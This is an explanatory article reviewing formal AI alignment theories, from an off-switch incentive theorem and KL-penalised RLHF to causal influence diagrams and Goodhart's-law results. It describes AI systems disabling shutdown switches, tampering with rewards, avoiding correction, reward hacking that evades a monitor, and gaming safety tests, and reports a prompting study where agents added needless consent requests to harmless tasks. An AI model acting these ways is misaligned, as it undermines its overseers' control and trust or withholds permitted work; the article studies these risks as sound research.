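# Which formal theories of AI alignment held up, and why

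## What counts as an alignment formalism, and as one that held up

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Daniel Filan, host of the research podcast AXRP, described it in 2021 as designing algorithms that learn about and pursue the goals of their users, their designers and society at large. An alignment formalism is a mathematical model of an AI system, or of the people overseeing it, built to state some part of this problem exactly or to solve it. Researchers have been building these models since about 2013. Developers and researchers still use some of them to train and analyse AI systems. Others hold up only as mathematics, and a few hardly hold up at all.

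### From a worry to a theorem

One worry about AI is that a system might stop people from switching it off. Nobody can prove or refute this as stated, because it doesn't specify the kind of system or what the system stands to gain. To formalize it, a researcher picks a situation simple enough to calculate. Suppose a system receives a positive reward R if it finishes its task, and nothing if someone switches it off first, which happens with probability p. The system can also disable the switch beforehand, which always works but reduces its reward by c.

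We can now define the system as having an incentive to disable the switch if it does better on average by disabling it than by leaving it alone. Leaving it alone yields R with probability 1 − p, for an average of (1 − p)R, while disabling it yields R − c. This gives a small theorem, that the incentive exists exactly when pR is greater than c. With a reward of 10, a 20% chance of shutdown and a cost of 1, the system averages 8 by leaving the switch alone and 9 by disabling it.

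The proof requires only that the system maximize its average reward, not that it have a survival instinct or malice. Its assumptions are also explicit, so people can dispute them. One is that the system learns nothing from a person's wish to stop it. A system that took the attempt as evidence that it was doing something wrong might prefer to leave the switch alone. Mathematics alone can't establish whether any real AI system resembles the model.

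### The vocabulary

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. "Always disable the switch" is a policy, and so is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. A reward is a number that scores what the system did. Utility is a more general measure of how good an outcome is by some agent's standards, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The 8 and the 9 above are expected utilities. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and an algorithm shifts its policy towards the ones that led to more reward.

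Much early alignment theory used this vocabulary because it fitted the impressive systems of the time. In *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a researcher recalls that before OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, people had in mind systems like the Go program AlphaGo, which could not coherently predict what humans prefer. One naive plan at the time was to take a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, infer from it a reward function representing human values, and train an AI to maximize that function. People saw many problems with the plan, and several formalisms began as attempts to repair it.

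Developers of language models use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy reward for what people want, and a language model trained only to maximize it can produce text that scores well but reads badly. So developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the model strays from a reference policy. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often a model that has already learned to follow instructions, though it can be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

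The penalty depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers x, and the unit is the nat. Say there are only two answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, and training moves the policy to an even split. The KL divergence is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), which comes to about 0.51 nats. (No change at all would give zero.) Now suppose that the reference policy gives B only once in a thousand times, and that training again adds 40 percentage points, taking B to 40.1%. This time the divergence is about 2.10 nats, four times as large for the same shift.

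*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives this property as a reason to regard KL as a safety-conscious measure, because other common measures of distance can stay small while a policy takes up an action that its reference almost never takes. In the formula in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the trained policy maximizes its reward minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To see the effect on training, suppose that in the two-answer case B earns a reward of 1, A earns nothing, and λ is 0.5. If the reference gave B 10% of the time, the best trained policy gives it about 45% of the time, but if the reference gave B only 0.1% of the time, the best policy gives it about 0.7% of the time. In practice there are far too many possible answers to compute the KL divergence exactly, so trainers estimate it from samples.

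Formalisms have different uses. A descriptive tool is used to analyse or measure systems that someone else designs, and the theorem about the switch is a very small example. A design proposal specifies how to build a safe AI system or training method. An example would be a rule for setting rewards so that pR never exceeds c.

### An argument about what the field abandoned

In the mid-2020s, a participant in an online discussion of AI alignment asked which ideas the field had more or less abandoned, and offered a list. The list included impact measures, which penalize an AI system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. It also included quantilizers, which pick at random from the better-scoring part of what a trusted policy would do instead of taking the highest-scoring action, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which models a person and a machine working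 towards a goal that only the person knows. The other entries were looser proposals with less mathematics.

In the replies, one person asked whether "abandoned" meant rightly abandoned or only abandoned in fact, and the list's author meant the latter. Another argued that quantilization was in use, since the KL penalty is a more elegant version of it, and that developers had adopted the penalty because their models' output became incoherent without it, mostly not out of concern for alignment. Someone agreed that the field had largely dropped CIRL, but thought the idea was basically right and just hard to protect against mistakes in its assumptions.

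So people called quantilizers either dead or widely used, and CIRL either dead or correct, depending on what they took survival to mean. This confusion goes back to at least November 2023, when *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of active research programs, criticized the field for having "nearly no ratchet", meaning no shared knowledge of which work people had given up, which they had renamed, and why.

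### Tests of survival

Four tests make the disagreement more tractable. They ask for different evidence, and a formalism can pass one and fail the rest.

Use by outsiders is the easiest to check. Authors tend to keep working on their own ideas, so the test is whether other people took the formalism up in experiments, training, evaluation or further theory. Further theory is the weakest evidence of these, because people can extend a theory for a while without being convinced of its foundations. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, for example, builds a new model on quantilizers but also reports its author's growing suspicion that quantilizers are the wrong place to start.

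A harder test is whether the formalism changed a decision, such as how a developer trained a model or which checks an evaluator ran. Answering that requires knowing what would have happened without the formalism, and companies seldom publish their reasons. If the forum reply has the history right, the KL penalty easily passes this test as a training method, but quantilizers played no part in the decision to use it.

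A formalism can also be judged by its predictions. The switch theorem predicts that a system of the kind it describes should stop disabling the switch once the cost of doing so rises above pR. An experimenter could test this by varying the cost and looking for the threshold. If a formalism is compatible with every possible result, the experiment can't support it. Some formalisms make no predictions about any existing system, which doesn't refute them but does mean that experiments can't support them.

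The last test is whether the formalism's core claim survives revision. Suppose that experimenters found systems leaving the switch alone even when pR was greater than c. A theorist might add a term for what the system learns from a person's wish to stop it, and derive a new threshold. The revised theory would keep the core claim that a comparison of expected utilities determines what the system does, and experiments could still refute it. A theorist who instead said only that "systems sometimes resist shutdown" would have abandoned that claim.

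A formalism need not pass all four to have held up. If outsiders use it, and it either changed a decision or came through a test of its predictions, it has held up on any reasonable reading. A formalism that only its own authors still work on has not yet held up. The difficult cases are in between, and for those it helps to ask what exactly has survived.

### The name, the idea and the guarantee

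A formalism's name survives if people still cite it, and its idea survives if people still use its central argument, under any name. Its guarantee survives if the proven result still applies where people use the formalism, which requires its assumptions to hold there. The switch theorem's name and idea could easily survive without its guarantee. People might keep citing it in discussions of chatbots, with good reason to worry about shutdown, although nobody could write down R, p or c for a chatbot or show that it maximizes anything.

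*Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) surveyed the methods of the day and explained how to cast every one of them as an instance of CIRL. Within a decade, CIRL was on the forum's list of abandoned ideas. These judgements are compatible, because a framework general enough to describe every approach gives a developer little reason to choose one over another, and people can stop using it without changing their methods.

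People can also keep an idea after forgetting the arguments for it. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a blog post, "Prosaic AI alignment", that researchers should prepare for powerful AI that arrives without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence. Morgan S (2026) wrote in a tenth-anniversary retrospective, *Prosaic AI alignment*, that the post's outlook had become more or less standard, even if people had forgotten the original arguments. That may be harmless for an outlook, but it is more serious for a theorem, because people who have forgotten the proof have usually forgotten its assumptions too and will not notice when those assumptions fail.

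### Mathematical success, uptake and citations

A theorem can be correct, deep and exactly what its author was looking for without any engineer ever using it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early formal work, called part of its research "deconfusion". According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares of MIRI said in 2015 that the guiding question was what researchers would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. A 2018 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, repeatedly cautioned readers against linking the research directly to applications. Calling such work a failure because no laboratory adopted it means judging it by a standard its authors had rejected in advance. Still, a result that nobody can connect to an AI system has not made one safer, and people who paid for the work in the hope of safer AI may reasonably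 want to know that.

Wide use can also make a formalism look better than it is. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two imaginary researchers. Alice works on something hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and stops. Bob works on something easy, gets toy results, and keeps his motivation and funding. If the field works like that, some ideas survive partly because they gave people something to publish. The story is an argument, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to give tested predictions and changed decisions more weight than the number of users.

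Citation counts are even weaker evidence. A high count shows that many authors knew of a paper and thought it worth mentioning, but they may have trained a model with its method, mentioned it briefly among related work, or disagreed with it. Counts are harder still to compare between fields, because a paper on training language models has far more potential citers than one on mathematical logic. Counts can also miss the use of an idea altogether. RLHF Book traces KL control back to work on dialogue agents in 2017 and on fine-tuning pretrained models in 2020. A developer who learned the method from that work would have no reason to cite quantilizers, however similar they are. A count is most informative when it falls to almost zero, because authors have then probably stopped using even the idea's name.

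### The choice of cases

The cases below range from methods that developers apply to language models to theorems in mathematical logic. Each centres on a definition, theorem or fitted equation precise enough for an outsider to check or use, and each has been public long enough to have a track record. The cases include formalisms that researchers dropped as well as those still in use, because a trait shared by the survivors doesn't explain why they held up if the failures had it too.

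Hindsight still shaped the selection. These are prominent cases whose outcomes were largely known, and forgotten formalisms could not be included. The share that held up is therefore not an estimate of a new formalism's chances. Most formal programs running in 2026 are too new for the same tests, so the only available evidence about them is how closely they resemble older work whose outcome is known.

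## Causal influence diagrams for analysing incentives

The off-switch theorem requires numerical values for the reward, the chance of shutdown and the penalty for disabling the switch. Nobody has these values for most AI systems, but designers often know roughly what affects what. A causal influence diagram (CID) records only that structure, and a researcher can use it to work out which parts of the world a system could benefit from influencing.

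Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems that optimize an objective. Much of this research comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group.

### The diagram and the model behind it

A CID consists of nodes joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. A decision node represents a choice the system makes, a utility node represents something it maximizes, and chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means the variable at the arrow's start may directly affect the one at its end. An arrow into a decision node means the system can observe the variable before it chooses. The missing arrows are the strongest assumptions because each one rules out a direct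 effect.

The exact definitions need more detail than the diagram gives, so they use a structural causal influence model (SCIM), ⟨G, E, F, P⟩. G is the diagram. E contains one random variable for each node, representing whatever the diagram leaves out, and P is a probability distribution under which these variables are independent. For every node except the decision, F contains a function that computes the node's value from its random variable and the nodes with arrows into it. The decision has no function until the system adopts a policy, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes.

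Many SCIMs can fit the same diagram, so a diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one of them has it. The 2021 results cover diagrams with a single decision.

### A recommender with clicks as its reward

One of the 2021 paper's two examples is a system that picks posts for a user and receives clicks as its reward. The system consults a model of the user's original opinions and then chooses the posts. These affect the number of clicks directly, because some posts suit the user better than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. So the diagram contains the path

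posts → influenced opinions → clicks

and the designers would rather the system didn't exploit it. A more emotional user may be easier to predict, and stirring up emotions may therefore be a good way to get clicks.

Suppose a moderate user clicks on a balanced post with probability 0.5 and on a polarizing post with probability 0.4. Polarizing posts soon polarize the user, who then clicks on them with probability 0.8. In the long run, the system averages 0.8 clicks per post by showing polarizing posts and 0.5 by showing balanced ones, so the optimal policy is to show polarizing posts.

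To isolate the role of the user's opinions, imagine that the system shows polarizing posts but the opinions stay as balanced posts would have left them. The click rate drops from 0.8 to 0.4. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues gave, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d makes

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(X \leftarrow d) \mid o;\, \pi^*\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid o;\, \pi^*\,]$$

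Each side is an average under π*, U is the total utility, and o is what the system observes before deciding. U(X ← d) is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else followed from the system's actual decision. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so the recommender has this incentive on the user's opinions.

The proposed redesign rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. Polarizing posts now earn 0.4 however the user's opinions change, and balanced posts earn 0.5, so the optimal policy is to keep showing balanced posts. The new diagram has no path from the influenced opinions to the reward, but the arrow from posts to opinions remains because posts can still affect people.

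If developers train the prediction model on users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, its predictions will include the effect that the redesign should exclude. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) suggested training the model on data in which each user sees only one post. They also warned that a system with no incentive on one variable may still have an incentive on a proxy, another variable that tends to move with it, and may then make the same decisions.

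### Four incentives and their criteria

The instrumental control incentive is one of four concepts in the 2021 paper. Each has a proven criterion that anyone can check by tracing paths in the diagram.

| Incentive | Meaning | The diagram admits it when | Nodes in the recommender diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The system could achieve more by observing X before deciding | X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations | Original opinions, and the model of them |
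| Response incentive | Every optimal policy responds to changes in X | A directed path leads from X to the decision, after removal of useless information links | Original opinions, and the model of them |
| Value of control | The system could achieve more if it could also set X | A directed path leads from X to a utility node, after the same removal | Every node except the decision |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision affects utility by way of X | A directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node | Influenced opinions and clicks |

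Two variables are d-connected if information can pass between them along some path, whichever way the arrows point. Observing a common cause, or a variable in the middle of a chain, blocks the path. A common effect blocks the path unless the system observes it or something downstream of it. An information link is useless if, given everything else the system knows, the observation is not d-connected to any utility that the decision can affect.

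An instrumental control incentive on X is possible exactly when a path leads from the decision through X to a utility node, and the proof is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision cannot change X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect utility. In both cases, giving X the value it would have had under a different decision leaves utility the same, so there is no incentive. Conversely, if the diagram has such a path, we can build a model in which each node on the path copies the one before it and every other node is zero. Utility then equals the decision, which can be 0 or 1, so the optimal choice is 1. Giving X the value it would have had under a choice of 0 lowers utility to 0, so the incentive exists.

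Value of information and response incentives are easy to confuse, and the paper separates them with the example of a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the grades, and gender affects neither. The diagram admits a response incentive on race because the model uses the school, which depends on race. Race has no value of information because it doesn't improve the prediction once the model knows the school. If the university withholds the school, the response incentive disappears, but race now has value of information, so the model would use race if another input revealed it.

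### How the definitions changed

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) started with two concepts, observation incentives, which corresponded to value of information, and intervention incentives, which corresponded to value of control. Carey and colleagues objected a year later that these covered things the system had no way of doing. Under these definitions, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

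The new definitions required a route from the decision to the variable (the control incentive) or from the variable to the decision (the response incentive). They relied on counterfactuals like the one above, in which the user sees one kind of post but has the opinions that another kind would have produced. The 2019 models contained only conditional probabilities, which can't express this, so the 2020 paper introduced the SCIM. The 2021 paper combined the earlier work, restored the older names for the 2019 concepts, renamed the control incentive and filled a gap in the proofs about value of information. The working group lists both earlier papers as superseded.

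The broad concepts are still useful because a diagram is only an approximation. If a variable that the system supposedly can't reach has value of control, an overlooked route to it would matter. The 2019 paper's example is Super Mario, in which the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code.

These revisions count in the formalism's favour. Neither changed the core claim that paths in a causal graph determine which incentives are possible. The control incentive also rules out more than the 2019 intervention incentive did, which makes it easier to refute. The same isn't true of the response incentive, since in the university example there is a response incentive on race even though race has no value of information.

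### From diagnosis to design

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies it in a small grid world where an agent is supposed to gather diamonds. The program that computes the agent's reward initially rewards rocks by mistake. Visiting the user corrects the program, but the agent can also change the program's settings by stepping on certain tiles. An optimal standard agent sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, and gathers both. In the causal influence diagram, the warning sign is a path from the action through the later reward function to the reward.

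One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. The diagrams show that its incentives then depend on how it plans for future changes to that function. If it expects its future self to follow a changed reward function, it has an incentive to preserve the current one, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it instead plans as if it would control all its future actions, it has no such incentive. It then gathers diamonds and neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles.

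These results rest on assumptions that appear in the diagrams as missing arrows, such as that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. Everitt and colleagues thought such assumptions would be easy to miss without a causal model, and acknowledged that many settings don't fully satisfy them. They traced the remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007 and the planning trick to a 2016 paper on interruptible agents. Here the diagrams served as a descriptive tool, explaining when existing proposals work.

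*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses causal influence diagrams to construct a training method. The designer first marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might qualify. The system then learns only from the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To compute these effects, the designer gives the delicate part the values it would have had under some default behaviour. The simplest option is to freeze it at its present value, as in the recommender with predicted clicks.

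Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and did no meaningful harm to accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that ordinary side effects are unlikely to do harm. They called proving stability an open challenge, and pointed out that several earlier methods had relied on stability without acknowledging it.

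The working group also applied the approach to topics other than rewards. In "Honesty Is the Best Policy" (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors formally defined intention and deception in causal models, gave graphical criteria, and ran experiments on reinforcement-learning agents and language models.

### Did a diagram change how a laboratory trains its systems?

The closest case is MONA, a Google DeepMind method for preventing multi-step reward hacking, in which a system sets up an exploit in one step and is rewarded for it in a later one (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by crediting early actions with later rewards. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be. The paper proves that an action has an instrumental control incentive on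 every later state and reward under ordinary training, but only on the immediate state, reward and approval under MONA.

In one experiment, a language model reviewed synthetic loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and a monitor didn't catch it. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this. The hacking returned when the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model would later achieve. That fits the theory, since such approval restores a path from the action through its consequences to the reward.

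So experiments confirmed the incentive analysis's prediction about training. It is less clear whether a diagram inspired the method, since the paper first argues for short-sighted optimization and then uses a diagram to formalize the argument. But some influence is plausible, because the paper describes the 2021 recommender as a special case of MONA, and Sebastian Farquhar had worked on path-specific objectives. The paper recommended against training the systems of the day with MONA, because the risks were still limited. It is therefore good evidence that a leading laboratory used a diagram to justify a training method in research, but it provides no evidence that a diagram changed how the laboratory trains its products.

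### New uses in 2025 and 2026

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models build their own CIDs before starting a task, using the working group's software library, PyCID. The model then receives the diagram as text in its prompt, reasons about likely consequences, and revises the diagram as it works.

GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful or risky tasks was higher than with existing safety prompts by 54 percentage points on MobileSafetyBench (phone control), 16 on RedCode-Exec (harmful code, from 30.78% to 46.88%) and 13 on AgentHarm. The share of successful attacks on RedCode-Exec fell from 54.23% to 41.84%. But on harmless phone tasks, the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by up to 14%, mainly because the models asked for consent before reading text messages.

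Outsiders have put the diagram's name and notation to practical use here, but this hardly tests the theory. The software checks each graph for faults such as cycles, but not whether its arrows match the world. The prompt then asks the model to think about consequences but doesn't apply any of the four criteria, so the theory's guarantee doesn't hold. The benefit could come simply from making the model list consequences in an orderly way.

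*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends SCIMs so that modellers can assemble large models from smaller ones and run them over many periods. These models can also represent how an agent forms its memories, instead of assuming that its beliefs are rational. The framework is meant mainly for economics and policy simulation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to formalize the problem of getting a system to reveal what it knows. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites the 2021 criteria as a way to describe the incentives a system already has, whereas its own aim is to install new incentives and measure whether behaviour changes.

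### Objections and replies

People draw these diagrams by hand and can get them wrong. According to the 2021 paper, the analyst must know the causal relationships, but many of them follow from design choices. For example, a developer who wrote a reward function knows what it depends on. When the structure is uncertain, the analysis is quick enough to repeat for several candidate diagrams. Researchers can also check a diagram against experiments, using algorithms from *Discovering Agents* (2022) that identify decision and utility variables from interventional data. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) adds a procedure for turning a causal graph into an influence diagram, though someone still has to supply the graph and specify where the value lies.

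Even a correct diagram can mislead if it models agents at the wrong level. Many reinforcement-learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts their reward. The actor maximizes the critic's prediction and the critic minimizes its own error, so neither maximizes the reward itself. If a diagram treats them as separate agents, the 2021 criterion suggests that neither has an incentive to manipulate the environment, although the whole system seems to pursue reward.

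Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) resolved the puzzle in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They proved that a simpler, single-agent diagram is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that matching interventions on the two models give matching results. In the simpler diagram, the agent maximizes the true reward, and the path through the environment reappears.

Groups don't always behave like a single agent, however. The same researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on pollution levels, and tried to predict the results by treating each country as an agent. Compared with a baseline that ignored changes in citizens' preferences, this method reduced the error by 95.0% under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting system and by 88.6% under median voting. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the method's error was 9.3% higher than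 the baseline's.

Another objection is that the definitions refer to optimal policies, and no real system is optimal. The 2019 paper replied that systems approach rational behaviour as they become more intelligent. This is more persuasive for future systems than for current ones, and it doesn't guarantee that a trained system pursues the objective in the diagram. The MONA paper notes that a model with a "character" instilled by its developers may pursue reward hacks even if its reinforcement learning gave it no incentive to do so.

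The 2019 paper also acknowledged that its intervention incentives make sense only for agents that reason causally. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt later showed in "Robust agents learn causal world models" (2024) that a system needs a causal model to generalize robustly when conditions change, as the Causal Incentives group summarizes the result. If so, systems that cope well with new conditions have the kind of knowledge that the incentive analysis assumes, though the theorem does not show what they use it for.

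The most serious limitation is that diagrams show which incentives are possible but not how strong they are. An arrow means only that one variable *can* depend on another, so according to the reward-tampering paper, a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present. Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that almost all probability distributions produce the dependencies that a causal graph permits. The 2019 paper suggests that a similar result probably holds for incentives, which would partly address this limitation.

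But "almost all" includes cases where the incentive is tiny. Suppose that polarized users in the recommender example clicked with probability 0.51 instead of 0.8. Polarizing would still be optimal, but its advantage would shrink from 0.30 to 0.01, and the diagram would be the same. A designer can't tell these cases apart without the numbers that the diagram was meant to make unnecessary, but can still rule an incentive out without them, as long as the diagram leaves out no real influence.

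## Kinds of Goodhart's law and definitions of reward hacking

A causal influence diagram can show that a recommender may gain from polarizing its users, but not how much worse off the users become as clicks increase. Goodhart's law concerns the second problem. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) credit the better-known version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

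Some alignment researchers have turned Goodhart's law into theory by classifying the ways a measure can fail, and others by trying to define exactly when a proxy reward is safe to optimize.

### Four ways a measure can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagined someone who has a goal G but can only observe a proxy M, and therefore selects for high M. They distinguished four mechanisms by which this can fail to achieve G.

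In the *regressional* kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raises the score. If a reward model scores a hundred equally good answers with small random errors, the top-scoring answer is the one with the largest upward error.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selecting for a proxy leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a few autonomous cars in a traffic simulator to maximize the average speed of all vehicles. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

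In the *causal* kind, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are longer, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. A language model trained on its scores will then write longer answers that are no better.

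*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the traditional story, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. An AI version would be a model that recognizes a safety test and behaves well so that its developers will deploy it.

### The regressional case with normal noise

Suppose that the score is M = G + ε, where the goal G and the noise ε are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. What is the expected value of G when M = m?

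Let k be Cov(G, M)/Var(M). The quantity G − kM is then uncorrelated with M, and for variables that are jointly normal this makes it independent of M. Its average is therefore zero whatever the score, so the expected value of G is km. Since the noise is independent of the goal, Cov(G, M) is just the variance of G, and

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m$$

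If the goal and the noise have equal variances, a proxy score of 4 gives an expected goal value of 2. If the noise has three times the variance of the goal, the same score gives only 1.

A high score overstates the true value on average, but a higher score still predicts a higher true value. If the true value and the error have equal variances, a score of 6 gives an expected true value of 3. Manheim and Garrabrant called this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that it is also the easiest kind of Goodhart's law to correct for, because anyone who knows the two variances can use Bayes' rule to discount the score.

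### How the tails of the noise change the outcome

This result depends on large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. To see why, suppose that half of a model's answers are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0), and that we keep only answers that score at least m. A bad answer is kept if its noise ε is at least m, and a good one if its noise is at least m − 1. The odds that a kept answer is good are therefore P(ε ≥ m − 1) to P(ε ≥ m).

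The table shows the share of good answers among those we keep. The normal and exponential noise both have a variance of 1. In the power-law case, the chance that the noise is at least x is 1/x³ for any x above 1.

| Minimum score | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

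With normal noise, each extra point of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so very high scores come almost entirely from good answers. With exponential noise, the factor is constant, and stricter selection stops helping. With power-law noise, an error of 101 is barely rarer than an error of 100, so a score of 101 is almost no evidence of quality. The power-law noise has the smallest variance of the three, 0.75, so the proxy with this noise correlates best with quality before selection, but it does worst under strict selection.

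El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected goal levels off with exponential noise, but with power-law noise it rises and then falls back to its value without selection. They also estimated that, in such cases, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, and that choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

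*When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a more general version for independent noise. If the noise has a tail lighter than an exponential, stronger selection keeps raising the goal's expected value. That value instead returns to its starting average if the noise is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended this work to RLHF, where the KL penalty can also fail under heavy tails.

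*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies outcomes by what happens to the expected goal as selection becomes ever stricter. The law is benign if the goal still reaches its maximum even though its correlation with the proxy fades to zero, weak if the goal stays short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had used "strong" for a negative correlation among the top scores, so their power-law case is strong in their paper but only weak by the 2025 definition.

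An obvious objection is that real errors are seldom independent of the goal. A critic of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave the example of smiling faces, which normally indicate happy people but wouldn't in a world full of lifeless copies of faces. One of the post's writers, replying to a different commenter, said they had set out to model only regressional Goodhart and thought extremal Goodhart was more important overall.

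Optimizing a proxy can go much worse when its noise depends on the goal, even if the dependence removes errors from the best cases. Suppose the goal has a standard normal distribution, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 when the goal is between −1 and 1 but is zero everywhere else. Extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle, so the expected goal levels off near 1 as the score rises. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, the expected goal would grow without limit.

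Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors occur mostly when the goal is low, and strict selection on the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose designers underestimated how far its suggestions would shift the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, but the version with the highest proxy score reached 986.

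### Unhackable rewards

All of these results start from a probability distribution for the errors, which developers don't have for a real reward model. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked instead when a proxy is safe whatever path training takes. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The proxy reward and the gold reward, which represents what people actually want, are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

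$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{gold}}(\pi) > J_{\text{gold}}(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the gold reward (1 against 2), so the pair is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

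But suppose the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the gold reward, so the second proxy is now hackable too.

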